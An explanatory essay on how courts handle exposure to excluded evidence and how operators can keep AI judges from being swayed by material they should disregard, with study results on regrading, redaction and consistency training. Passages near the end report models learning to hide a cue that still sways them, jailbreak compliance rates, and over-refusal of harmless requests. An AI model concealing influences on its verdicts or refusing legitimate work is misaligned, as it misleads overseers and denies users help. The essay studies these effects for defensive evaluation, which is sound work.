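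The judges did better in two situations. They disregarded a confession that the police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer, and the outcome of a search did not seem to affect whether they thought the police had been justified in making it. Mock jurors in other experiments struggled to disregard illegally obtained evidence and the outcomes of searches. Perhaps judges find it easier to follow rules whose purpose they accept and that they apply often. But the experiments used different cases, so they are not a direct comparison of judges with jurors.

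### Reasons for the presumption that do not depend on psychology

Courts have always based the presumption that jurors follow instructions partly on practical grounds. In *Richardson v. Marsh*, the Supreme Court described it as "rooted less in the absolute certitude that the presumption is true" than in a practical compromise between the interests of the state and the defendant. Without limiting instructions, a judge would have to either exclude evidence that has a legitimate use or let jurors use it for any purpose, and prosecutors would often have to try co-defendants separately.

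Another reason is consistency across the law. The presumption that jurors follow instructions supports many rules besides the one on co-defendants' confessions, including some that admit more damaging evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's official summary of *Samia* (2023) repeats an earlier warning that unnecessary exceptions would make inroads into the whole code of criminal evidence. That is a reason to limit exceptions even if jurors are known to struggle with a particular instruction.

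The presumption that jurors follow instructions also spares appeal courts from having to decide whether improper material affected a verdict, which they are badly placed to do. In Arizona, for example, appellate judges may have to estimate the probability that improper remarks influenced the jurors. They cannot have the same jury decide the case again without having heard the remarks, and a retrial is expensive. The operator of an AI judge can usually repeat an assessment without the excluded material for the price of another model call, so this reason for trusting an instruction is much weaker for AI judges.

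Some rules of evidence can achieve their purpose even when jurors only partly follow an instruction to disregard evidence. Lawyer-client privilege, for example, exists to encourage people to speak openly to their lawyers. An instruction that makes jurors give a leaked conversation much less weight may preserve most of that encouragement. But when a judge excludes evidence because it would mislead the jury, any weight jurors still give it can make the verdict less accurate, so whether the instruction is good enough depends on how closely they follow it.

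Sklansky argues that even the institutional reasons are weaker than courts suppose. If courts assumed that instructions never worked, most of the law of evidence would survive, because judges usually apply it by keeping evidence from the jury. Most mistakes would not require a new trial either, since they would not have changed the result. Some states have already given up on particular limiting instructions. In California, for example, jurors may use a witness's earlier, inconsistent statement as proof of what it asserts as well as to assess the witness's honesty.

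Sklansky recommends that courts treat an instruction as a request that jurors will probably follow to some extent, especially if the judge explains it. A court that needs certainty would have to exclude the evidence in advance or declare a mistrial. A well-explained request may be enough for ordinary hearsay, where the concern is that jurors may trust a second-hand statement too much. He thinks it may not be enough for evidence that appeals to racial prejudice, because jurors may find such evidence especially hard to put aside and a court may not want to accept any chance that it affected the verdict.

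## Experts exposed to excluded material

An expert witness resembles an AI judge more closely than a juror does. Jurors hear a trial once and usually give a verdict without reasons. An expert, such as a psychiatrist or a fingerprint examiner, works from a file, writes a report explaining the opinion, and can redo the work if a court removes part of the file.

An expert who hands back a document still remembers it, so the revised opinion resembles the verdict of an AI judge that can see an earlier score but has been told to disregard it. An operator can remove the AI judge's exposure by deleting the score from the prompt and calling the judge again. For a baseline opinion formed without the document, a court would need another expert who had never seen it.

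### Letting experts use inadmissible material

The most permissive response is to let the expert use the material. Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted and summarised in *Rule 703 Bases of an Expert’s Opinion Testimony*, allows an expert to rely on inadmissible information if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. For example, a doctor can base a diagnosis partly on what a patient's relatives said, even if their statements are hearsay.

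The rule is stricter about telling the jury. The side that called the expert may disclose the inadmissible information only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. The rule's committee note, reproduced by Justia, describes this as a presumption against disclosure. *Rule of Evidence 703*, a lawyer's commentary from Schachtman Law, notes that disclosure doesn't make the information admissible. A court that allows disclosure should consider a limiting instruction. Minnesota is stricter in criminal cases, where the comment on its rule, published by the Minnesota Legislature, says courts should not admit the inadmissible basis of an expert's opinion at all.

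Rule 703 lets experts weigh information that it mostly keeps from jurors, and it doesn't require experts to ignore anything. As a result, jurors may hear an opinion without hearing everything behind it, which makes it hard for them to judge how much of the opinion depends on the missing information.

Courts have disagreed about who must check that an expert's opinion has an adequate basis. Imwinkelried (2022), in *(Partial) Clarity*, quotes a complaint by the committee on the evidence rules that many courts let the jury decide whether an expert relied on sufficient facts. The committee thought judges should decide this before admitting the opinion.

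An expert's opinion may still have been influenced by excluded material even if the remaining evidence is enough to support it. Suppose an engineer reads ten inspection records and an email in which the owner admits fault, then concludes that poor maintenance caused a bridge to collapse. The court later bars any use of the email. The ten records may be enough to support the engineer's conclusion, but the engineer read them already knowing about the admission and might have found them inconclusive otherwise.

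### Proving an independent basis

Courts have dealt with that problem most thoroughly in cases about compelled testimony. The witnesses mostly described events they knew about rather than giving expert opinions, but the courts had to decide whether a witness's account was influenced at all by material the witness was not supposed to use.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to incriminate themselves. The government can compel them to testify if it grants immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because it leaves both sides "in substantially the same position" as if the witness had stayed silent, so the legal baseline is a prosecution that was never exposed to the testimony.

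A defendant only needs to show that he testified under immunity about matters related to the prosecution. The prosecution must then prove that its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of that testimony. The Court said this protection does not depend on the prosecutors' good faith.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Kastigar v. United States*, doubted that even honest prosecutors could know whether they had complied, because information might pass through an organisation with hundreds of employees without the prosecutor finding out. OpenAI was in a similar position before it built software to check what its graders had received.

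The most demanding application was *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, had testified to Congress under immunity for six days about secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels. Television networks broadcast his testimony live. A jury later convicted him on three counts.

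The prosecutors had carefully avoided North's testimony, but many of their witnesses had not. One senior Justice Department official watched it in his office because he was leading a team that prepared the Attorney General to testify. Robert McFarlane, a former National Security Advisor, asked to appear before Congress again after hearing North, then revised his earlier account and recalled things he had not remembered the first time. He later testified at North's trial.

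The trial judge accepted that North's testimony had refreshed some witnesses' memories, but saw no problem if what they said was true. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the law prohibits using the testimony even if it leads to the truth. The court imagined a witness who has completely forgotten an event, hears the defendant's compelled account from the public gallery, and then remembers. The refreshed memory might be accurate, but the prosecution would have obtained it by using the defendant's words.

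The court also rejected the trial judge's reliance on investigators' warnings to witnesses not to repeat anything they had learned from North's testimony. North argued that witnesses could not possibly filter every answer this way, and the court agreed that the warnings were not enough. Reading the witnesses' transcripts could not settle the matter either, because they would reveal the use of North's testimony only where a witness identified it as the source. Checking an AI judge's explanation for mentions of an earlier score has the same weakness.

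The D.C. Circuit therefore vacated the convictions and ordered a hearing to review the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecution had to show that, more likely than not, neither the witnesses nor the prosecutors questioning them had used North's testimony in any way. It could do so by proving that a witness had never been exposed to it, or that the witness's testimony contained nothing beyond what the prosecution had "canned", meaning recorded and stored, before the exposure. The use of evidence that failed this test could be excused only if the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

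After the prosecution asked for a rehearing in *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented, calling a requirement to record testimony in advance an "unwarranted departure from current law". The majority replied that it had not imposed that requirement. In its second opinion, *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), it said that prosecutors could use any method that worked, and that a judge might safely find no influence if a witness had seen only a newspaper headline. But some witnesses might honestly say that they could not tell how much the exposure had affected them, and that uncertainty would count against the prosecution because it had the burden of proof.

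### When witnesses say they can separate the two

North himself became such a witness in the trial of John Poindexter, his former superior, who had also testified to Congress under immunity. North had watched Poindexter's testimony on television and studied it for days while preparing his own defence. He told the court he could not say whether his evidence came from living through the events or from studying the testimony.

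According to the prosecutor's final report, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the trial judge concluded from North's demeanour and inconsistencies that he was pretending to have no independent memory to help Poindexter. The judge let North testify.

In *United States of America v. John M. Poindexter* (1991), the D.C. Circuit reversed the convictions. It reasoned that even if North's claim that Poindexter's testimony had influenced him deserved no weight, the prosecution still had to prove that it had not. Disbelieving a witness who says he was affected is not evidence that he was unaffected. The trial judge had also admitted testimony from Kenneth deGraffenried, who said repeatedly that Poindexter's testimony had "strengthened" his "hazy recollection".

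The American Civil Liberties Union had proposed a simpler rule, under which a thoroughly exposed witness could repeat only what the prosecution had recorded beforehand. The D.C. Circuit declined to adopt it, so witnesses could still try to persuade a court that they could separate their own knowledge from what they had read or heard.

Paul Robson, a former banker, made that claim in *United States v. Allen* (2017), a Second Circuit case about the manipulation of LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. British regulators had compelled two of Robson's colleagues, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to testify. The regulators gave Robson the transcripts when they began a case against him, and he annotated them and took several pages of notes. He later became an important witness for the US prosecution of both men.

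Robson told the court that he could separate the effects of reading the transcripts. The trial judge accepted that Robson's evidence came from his "personal experience and observations", according to the law firm Shearman's note *Second Circuit Overturns Convictions*. The appeals court rejected that finding and dismissed the charges. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, reports that the court was most persuaded by an account Robson gave regulators before he read the transcripts. That account omitted or contradicted important parts of what he said later.

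The Second Circuit held that a "bare, generalized denial of taint" is not enough when a witness has materially changed his account after substantial exposure. The court could compare Robson's later account with his earlier one. This comparison was imperfect, since a witness can also change his account because lawyers ask different questions or because he has decided to cooperate. The prosecution had the burden of proof, so it had to rule out the transcripts as a cause of the change.

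### What an independent-basis hearing costs

These hearings are slow. In the prosecution of Blackwater security guards over a 2007 shooting in Baghdad, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held a three-week hearing with 25 witnesses, including the entire prosecution team, the lead FBI agents and all five defendants. Witnesses had read, and in some cases sought out, statements that the State Department had compelled the guards to make.

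The trial judge found that exposure had tainted much of the evidence, including another guard's journal, and dismissed the case. A written account is therefore useful as a baseline only if its author wrote it before the exposure or without drawing on what he had read.

The D.C. Circuit (2011) then reversed the dismissal. It held that the trial judge had wrongly excluded whole bodies of testimony when, at most, parts were tainted. A court has to separate the tainted parts from the rest where it can. That may be possible when a witness describes distinct events. It would be much harder when an expert combines everything in the file into one opinion, or when an AI judge gives a single score.

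### Keeping the material away from people who could use it

Keeping people away from the material in the first place avoids much of this difficulty. In the North case, the prosecutors avoided the congressional testimony, logged any exposure to it, and sealed the evidence they had already gathered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that they had not been exposed enough to make significant use of the testimony. The convictions still did not stand, because the testimony could have influenced the jury's verdict through the witnesses.

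A court has little left to investigate when the people whose evidence or decisions are in question never saw the material. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994), the trial judge had found that the indictment rested entirely on one witness, who had not received any of the improperly obtained information before testifying. In another case, described in a Justice Department brief, prosecutors went to a new grand jury and did not show it the defendant's testimony to the previous one.

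Under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 12.2(c), if a defendant facing the death penalty plans to offer expert evidence about his mental condition at sentencing, the court can order a psychiatric examination by an expert for the government. The results stay sealed from the lawyers on both sides unless the jury convicts him of a capital crime and he confirms that he still plans to offer the evidence. Prosecutors therefore cannot use his statements to the examiner when trying to prove his guilt.

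Filter teams do similar work on seized files. Government lawyers and agents who are not working on the case read the files first, remove communications protected by lawyer-client privilege, and pass the rest to the investigators. This keeps the investigators from seeing privileged material, but the team's own members still read it, and the arrangement depends on them recognising it and keeping it to themselves. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit stopped a filter team from reviewing files seized from a Baltimore law firm, partly because it thought a court should decide what was privileged.

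### Removing the person

If separation fails, a court can remove the person who saw the material. The D.C. Circuit discusses two earlier cases that show why courts disagree about whether removal should be automatic.

In *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), a prosecutor had read three volumes of a defendant's testimony without knowing that it was immunised. The Eighth Circuit concluded that he could not have put it completely out of his mind while preparing the case, and that the law barred even uses that produced no new evidence, such as planning a cross-examination. Several other appeals courts have criticised or rejected this approach, fearing that it would make prosecution impossible whenever a government lawyer had seen immunised testimony, even though the Supreme Court had held in *Kastigar* that the Constitution does not require full immunity from prosecution.

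In *United States v. Hinton* (1976), the Second Circuit adopted an automatic rule for grand juries. A grand jury had heard some 200 pages of a woman's immunised testimony and indicted her two years later. The court reversed her conviction because it considered examining the jurors' minds for signs of influence "impractical and unpalatable". The D.C. Circuit preferred to give the prosecution a hearing to try to prove that the testimony had not influenced the jurors. An automatic rule takes less work to apply and is more certain, but it sometimes discards a decision that the material did not affect.

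Courts take a similar approach when a party asks them to disqualify an expert who has switched to the opposing side. They commonly ask whether the party reasonably believed it had a confidential relationship with the expert, and whether it actually disclosed confidential information. The party doesn't have to show which sentence of the expert's new report came from that information, which would often be impossible.

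Patent cases use a narrower form of exclusion called a prosecution bar. Lawyers in a patent dispute may see an opponent's confidential technical plans, and some of them also draft patent applications for their own client. A lawyer could try to forget the plans and still write an application that covers them. The bar lets the lawyer work on the lawsuit but prohibits work on patent applications in the same field for a set period.

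In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, cited *FTC v. Exxon* (1980) for the point that people find it very hard to suppress selected information once they have learned it, however good their intentions. The court still did not bar every exposed lawyer. It required the party seeking a bar to show that the information triggering it, the activities it prohibits, its duration and its subject matter reasonably matched the risk. A lawyer who only litigates has little opportunity to misuse the information and may be the lawyer the client most needs.

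### Experiments with forensic examiners

Court decisions record what judges thought about an expert's exposure to excluded material, but not what the expert would have said without it. Researchers can test this better with forensic examiners, by giving them evidence they have already assessed and changing only the accompanying information about the case.

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners were told that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and were instructed to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

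Only one examiner still called the pair a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The instruction did not restore their original opinions. But five people is a very small sample, and nobody re-examined the prints without the story, so the study cannot separate the story's effect from examiners' ordinary inconsistency.

In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave six fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints each from their own past cases. Half of the pairs came with information that pointed away from the earlier decision, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

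| | Pairs examined | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| With misleading information | 24 | 4 |
| Without it | 24 | 2 |

A difference of two decisions could easily be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that examiners sometimes contradict themselves than that context causes them to. They also suggest that the first study's striking result may not be typical, perhaps because a notorious FBI error is an unusually strong reason to doubt a match.

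Interpreting DNA evidence can also require judgment, particularly when a sample mixes DNA from several people. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian used a sample from a real rape case. The original analysts knew about the case and had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. One agreed with the original conclusion, four found the data inconclusive, and twelve excluded the suspect.

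Context may explain the original conclusion, but the original analysts also worked in a different laboratory, and the 17 analysts disagreed among themselves without any context. Randomly assigning analysts to receive the context or not would be a firmer test.

### Recording findings before revealing context

Forensic examiners cannot avoid all potentially biasing information, because they need a suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile to make a comparison. An examiner who sees the suspect's DNA profile first might treat a doubtful signal in the crime-scene sample as real because it matches the profile, and dismiss an equally doubtful one that does not.

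As a remedy, *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposes that the analyst interpret the crime-scene sample and record the findings before seeing the suspect's profile. Someone else holds any information the analyst doesn't need for the comparison, such as a confession. Like "canning" a witness's testimony, this puts the examiner's opinion on record before the exposure.

A later version, linear sequential unmasking (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015), lets examiners revise their findings after seeing the suspect's material, because a comparison can reveal a real feature they missed. The procedure limits these revisions and requires examiners to document them, so the original finding stays on file and a defence lawyer can see what changed and ask why. If an examiner has already seen the suspect's profile, recording a finding afterwards doesn't provide this protection,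 and the laboratory would need to give the sample to someone who hasn't seen the profile.

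## Ways to obtain an unaffected assessment and to test for one

A laboratory can give a sample to an examiner who hasn't seen the suspect's profile. The operator of an AI judge can do the same more easily, by deleting the excluded material from the prompt and calling the same judge again. The other methods matter mainly when the operator can't remove the material cleanly.

### Removing the material and grading again

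To regrade a piece of work, a program builds a new prompt from the criteria and the work, and sends it to the judge in a new context with no earlier messages, notes or scores. The operator uses the new verdict and discards the old one.

This works because a language model's answer depends only on its weights, the text in its context, and the randomness in how it picks words. Reading an earlier score changes the context but not the weights. Once the score is removed from the context, the judge's marks follow the same distribution as if the judge had never seen it, so their mean is the unexposed baseline, S(x). A court can't do the same with a juror, because hearing a statement changes the juror's memory and the court can't restore the juror to an earlier state.

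Kapetanovic and colleagues regard leaving out irrelevant metadata as the direct safeguard where the workflow allows it. This also shortens the prompt, whereas their warning to disregard the metadata raised the average length of a call from 515 tokens to 546, and step-by-step analysis raised it to 606.

A new context does not remove everything:

- The judge may have read the essay and its published reviews in training, in which case knowledge of them is in the weights.
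- If a model summarised the essay after seeing a low score, the summary may dwell on the essay's faults. Notes that a judge saved after exposure carry the same risk.
- A judge that can search files may find the score again.

The operator can also bring the influence back by choosing which works to regrade. Suppose the operator regrades only essays with disappointing marks and keeps the higher mark for each. Even if both marks are free of outside influence and have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, keeping the higher one raises the expected mark by about 0.17. The operator should therefore decide which works to regrade, and which verdict will count, before seeing the new marks.

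### Having a model redact the file

A program can delete a metadata field, but it can't easily find a reviewer's opinion buried in a long email. A language model can find and remove the opinion before the judge reads the email.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested an early form of this with Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. The prompts were factual questions with a user's opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model extracted the question and any unbiased context in one call, then answered from the extracted text in a second call.

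| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question with the opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, plus an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| The original text followed by the redacted version | 74.5% |
| The redacted text alone | 80.3% |
| The question without any opinion | 82.0% |

The test used 200 prompts, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The model is three years old and newer ones may resist such opinions better, but the middle row is still a useful warning. Much of the benefit disappeared when the original text stayed in the prompt, so a redacted file has to replace the original.

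Redaction can remove too much. In a second task, the model commented on arguments that users said they liked or disliked. With redaction, its comments scored 3.82 out of 5 for objectivity, higher than the 3.0 they scored when the prompt contained no user opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the rewriting also removed slant from the arguments. That may be welcome in a neutral commentary, but a judge rating an argument's persuasiveness needs to see the slant.

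A model that rewrites a file can also damage it by accident. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long text when copying it, but did not measure how often. To save computation, they suggested having the model output only the parts to remove. This would also help with an AI judge, because a program can delete those parts without changing the rest of the author's wording.

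Redaction can also leave traces of the earlier assessment. A revised essay might include a defensive paragraph that makes sense only as a reply to a harsh review. An operator could test the redactor by attaching high and low earlier scores to essays at random, having the redactor remove them, and asking another model to guess which essays had the high scores. If it guesses right much more than half the time, the redactor is leaving clues. The scores need to be random because the second model could guess genuine ones just by reading the essays. This test would miss traces left by the author, such as the defensive paragraph, because the author never saw the random score.

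### Recording a verdict before disclosure

An operator can have the AI judge score the work before seeing the material, save that score outside the model, and only then disclose the material. This adapts sequential unmasking, a procedure used in forensic laboratories.

If the material must never count, the operator can stop after the first score. Disclosing the material makes sense when a later decision may legitimately use it. For example, a journal might want one rating of a paper on its own and another that takes the author's reply to reviewers into account.

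If a judge's first verdict stays in the context, the judge may have to disregard that too when it assesses the work again. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, ran two tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that suggest how a second verdict could go wrong. In one, they inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. The model ended up with that answer 33 percentage points more often than when it answered the question afresh. In the other, they asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered correctly, and it changed its answer 50% of the time.

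GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these were multiple-choice questions, not grading tasks. In any case, the operator can easily avoid the risk by running the second stage in a new context that contains the disclosed material but not the first score. The difference between the two scores, averaged over enough calls, is then the exposure effect for that piece of work.

### Training the judge to give the same answer

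Consistency training aims to make a model respond to a prompt that contains a cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. For an AI judge, the cue would be the material it is supposed to disregard. Unlike redaction, this training might help when nobody can remove the material from the work being judged, because the operator can create training examples by adding cues to clean essays.

In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers ordinary prompts. The developer then adds a biasing cue to each prompt and trains the model to give the same answer as before, so nobody has to know the right answer. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 this way with one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer, and tested it on other tasks and other cues. They also trained a control model on its own answers to ordinary prompts.

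The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model gave the answer a cue favoured with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it instead shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
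| Planted earlier answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the cue used in training fell by 86%, and the average effect of the others by 37%. The model acted as an AI judge, choosing the better of two responses, only in the last individual row, and there the training did no better than the control. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contained no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. An earlier score is visible text, so training might work better on it, but their results don't establish that.

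Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with activation consistency training, which acts on the model's internal representations. For each pair of prompts, training reduces

‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²

averaged over layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Here h is the representation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the representation in the original model. If an earlier score comes before an essay, the shared ending includes the whole essay. If the score comes last, very little is shared, so the training would have less to work with.

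Training on answers and training on representations worked about equally well against users who suggested wrong answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on answers, and 80.1% after training on representations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2% after training on answers and to 86.7% after training on representations, though the second gain is small enough to be chance.

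Their other experiment, on jailbreaks, shows that such training can go too far. A jailbreak is text wrapped around a harmful request to get a model to comply. On one set of jailbreaks, training on answers cut Gemini's compliance from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that were written to look harmful, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. Training on representations lowered both rates less, to 52.2% and 95.2%. Irpan and colleagues expected adding suitable harmless examples to the training to reduce the unnecessary refusals. An AI judge trained this way might similarly learn to ignore a reference answer that it was supposed to use.

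Both methods also train the model to copy how it behaves when the cue is absent. If a judge's scores are already unfair without the cue, it will learn to give similarly unfair scores when the cue is present.

The judge may also learn to stop mentioning a cue that still affects it, because the answers it learns to copy came from prompts without the cue and never mention it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. After training on answers, both models mentioned the cue much less often when their answers had moved towards it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the training reduced the influence of the cue it used but increased the influence of a planted earlier answer.

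Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the verdict. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let *p* be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and *q* the share that match it when it is absent. Each answer given with the cue present earns

r = −(p − q)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 if it does not. If *p* is 40% and *q* is 5%, a matching answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and any other answer earns +0.14. Training pushes *p* down until it equals *q*, and the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

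In Llama, rate matching reduced the influence of cues not used in training as much as the older method did, and in GPT-OSS-20B it reduced it more. It did not significantly reduce how often the models mentioned those cues, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the training cue less often. It needed only 64 training questions instead of about 2,000, but far more computation for each. These results come from two fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so a developer would have to test a trained judge on its actual grading task.

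### Subtracting the average effect

If seeing an earlier score lowers marks by 0.4 points on average, an operator might add 0.4 to every mark. If the new works resemble the ones used to measure the effect, this corrects the average but not individual marks, which may be enough for comparing two large groups.

Kapetanovic and colleagues' test of GPT-4.1 on one summary shows why adding back the average loss can fail to correct individual marks. The average loss was 0.43, but the estimated loss was about 0.82 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 0.05 after one of 3.9. Adding 0.43 to both marks would leave the first about 0.39 too low and make the second, which was nearly right, about 0.38 too high.

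More generally, suppose the effect on individual works has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Subtracting μ from every mark reduces the root-mean-square error from √(μ² + σ²) to σ. With μ = −0.4 and σ = 0.6, the error falls from 0.72 to 0.60. The correction removes only the part of the error that is the same for every work. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Popov found that constant preferences accounted for only about 18% of the variation that filename labels caused, so subtracting them would have left most of that variation.

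An operator could measure the material's effect separately for each type of work and each earlier score. Measuring it for each individual work would be most precise, but that requires scoring the work without the material, and the operator could then just use that score.

### The cost of withholding

Removing material helps only if the judge can do its job without it. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues reported an experiment in which a model revised its answers using feedback from an AI judge that lacked relevant material. In the instruction-following test, the judge saw the response but not the instruction. The requirements in that test were ones a program can check, such as a minimum length. For question answering the judge lacked the source of the facts, and for arithmetic it lacked the problem. The table shows how a program, without an AI judge, scored the answers after one revision.

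| | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |

In the instruction-following test, models given the uninformed judge's feedback fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 they had met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as unmet, and the other 146 broke when the models edited something else. In a smaller test with repeated feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

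Hiding the whole instruction from the judge is an extreme case, so Kumar and colleagues ran a follow-up in which the judge saw the user's request with the specific requirements removed. The score still fell by 8 percentage points. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On question answering, models did about as badly when told only to revise, so revision itself may explain the loss. The loss on arithmetic could be due to chance.

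These judges lacked material that the answers had to be consistent with. Deleting a random earlier score would not cause this problem. Before removing any material, the operator needs to work out which criteria, if any, depend on it.

### Material needed for one criterion and barred for another

A court sometimes has to let jurors hear evidence that they may use for one question but not another. The operator of an AI judge can instead put each question in a separate call. For example, a journal may need an author's name to check for conflicts of interest but not want the name to affect the paper's rating. One call can use the name to check for conflicts, while another rates the paper without it. A program then applies the journal's rules to the two results. The rating call must not receive the result of the conflict check, which could influence the rating as easily as the name could.

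Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that separation can help even when all the material is accurate. A judge checking news summaries for errors had a balanced accuracy of 77% when it could see the original article. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty sentences flagged and the share of sound sentences left alone, so guessing gives 50%.) Adding a correct reference summary written by a person lowered the judge's balanced accuracy to 62% and raised the share of sound sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. The judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference summary as errors, even when they were in the article.

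Adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points on questions with a single right answer. An operator could therefore check a summary's accuracy against the article in one call and use the reference summary in another, for example to see whether the summary being checked left out anything important.

Trimming the material can help when a judgment needs only part of it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on answers to questions by giving a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. An operator could also cut a worked solution down to its final answer, which would remove layout and phrasing that a judge might otherwise reward.

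Scoring each criterion in a separate call works less well when the criteria are hard to separate. An essay's overall rating may depend on how its evidence and style work together, which adding up separate marks could miss.

### Testing whether a judge is unaffected

If an operator has to leave the material in the prompt, the only way to find out whether the judge disregards it is to test the judge on the kind of work it will assess. A suitable test has these steps:

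1. Choose several hundred different works, including borderline ones, and assign the excluded material to them at random.
2. Before collecting any scores, decide how large an average shift and how many changed verdicts would be acceptable.
3. Score every work with and without the material, and in each case with and without the disregard instruction, using a new context for each call.
4. For each work, calculate the residual effect (the change that the material causes when the instruction is present) and the remaining distance from the unexposed baseline.
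5. Count the verdicts that changed, and in which direction.

The margin in the second step should depend on what the scores are for. If 2% of essays score less than 0.1 points above the pass mark, lowering every score by 0.1 points would fail that 2%. An operator who finds that acceptable could set the margin at 0.1.

The number of works needed depends on the margin and on how much the difference between paired scores varies from work to work. The table gives this number for an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion, assuming the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6.

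| Aim | Calculation | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift of 0.1 | (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.6/0.1)² | 283 |
| Show that the shift is smaller than 0.1 in either direction, if it is really zero | (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.6/0.1)² | 309 |

The first row uses a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out a shift of −0.1 or lower and one of +0.1 or higher. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.1 and +0.1. If the true shift were 0.05 instead of zero, the operator would need about 890 works, because the estimate would usually fall closer to +0.1.

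Finding no significant difference does not show that a judge is unaffected. Suppose an operator tests only 50 works and finds an average shift of 0.02. The standard error is 0.6/√50, or 0.085, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.19. The observed shift isn't significant, but the true shift could be well above the margin. With 50 works, the test would miss a real shift of 0.1 nearly four times out of five. With 10,000 works, a shift of 0.02 would be statistically significant but far too small to matter.

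The operator has to set the margin before seeing the result, because someone who sets it afterwards can choose the conclusion. In the compliance test in which GPT-4.1 received a warning, the estimated effect of a wrong label on accuracy was zero, and the 90% interval would run from roughly −4 to +4 percentage points. That result passes with a margin of five points and fails with a margin of three.

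The sample sizes refer to different works, not repeated calls on the same ones. Repeated calls reduce random variation within each work. If the true effect varies between works with a standard deviation of 0.3, and randomness between calls accounts for the rest of the variation, then averaging five calls per condition reduces the paired standard deviation from 0.6 to about 0.38. The equivalence test then needs 124 works instead of 309, but twice as many calls in total, so this makes sense mainly when suitable works are scarce.

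Testing whether the instruction helps requires a larger sample, because the test compares the material's effect with the instruction to its effect without the instruction. If those two effects vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting a difference of 0.1 between them takes about 566 works.

The fifth step is needed because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Imran and colleagues also count changes towards the cue and away from it separately. To estimate how many verdicts would change by chance, the operator can do two runs of the condition that includes the instruction but not the material. Fixing the random seed reduces chance changes but may not eliminate them, because the way a server groups requests can also alter the output.

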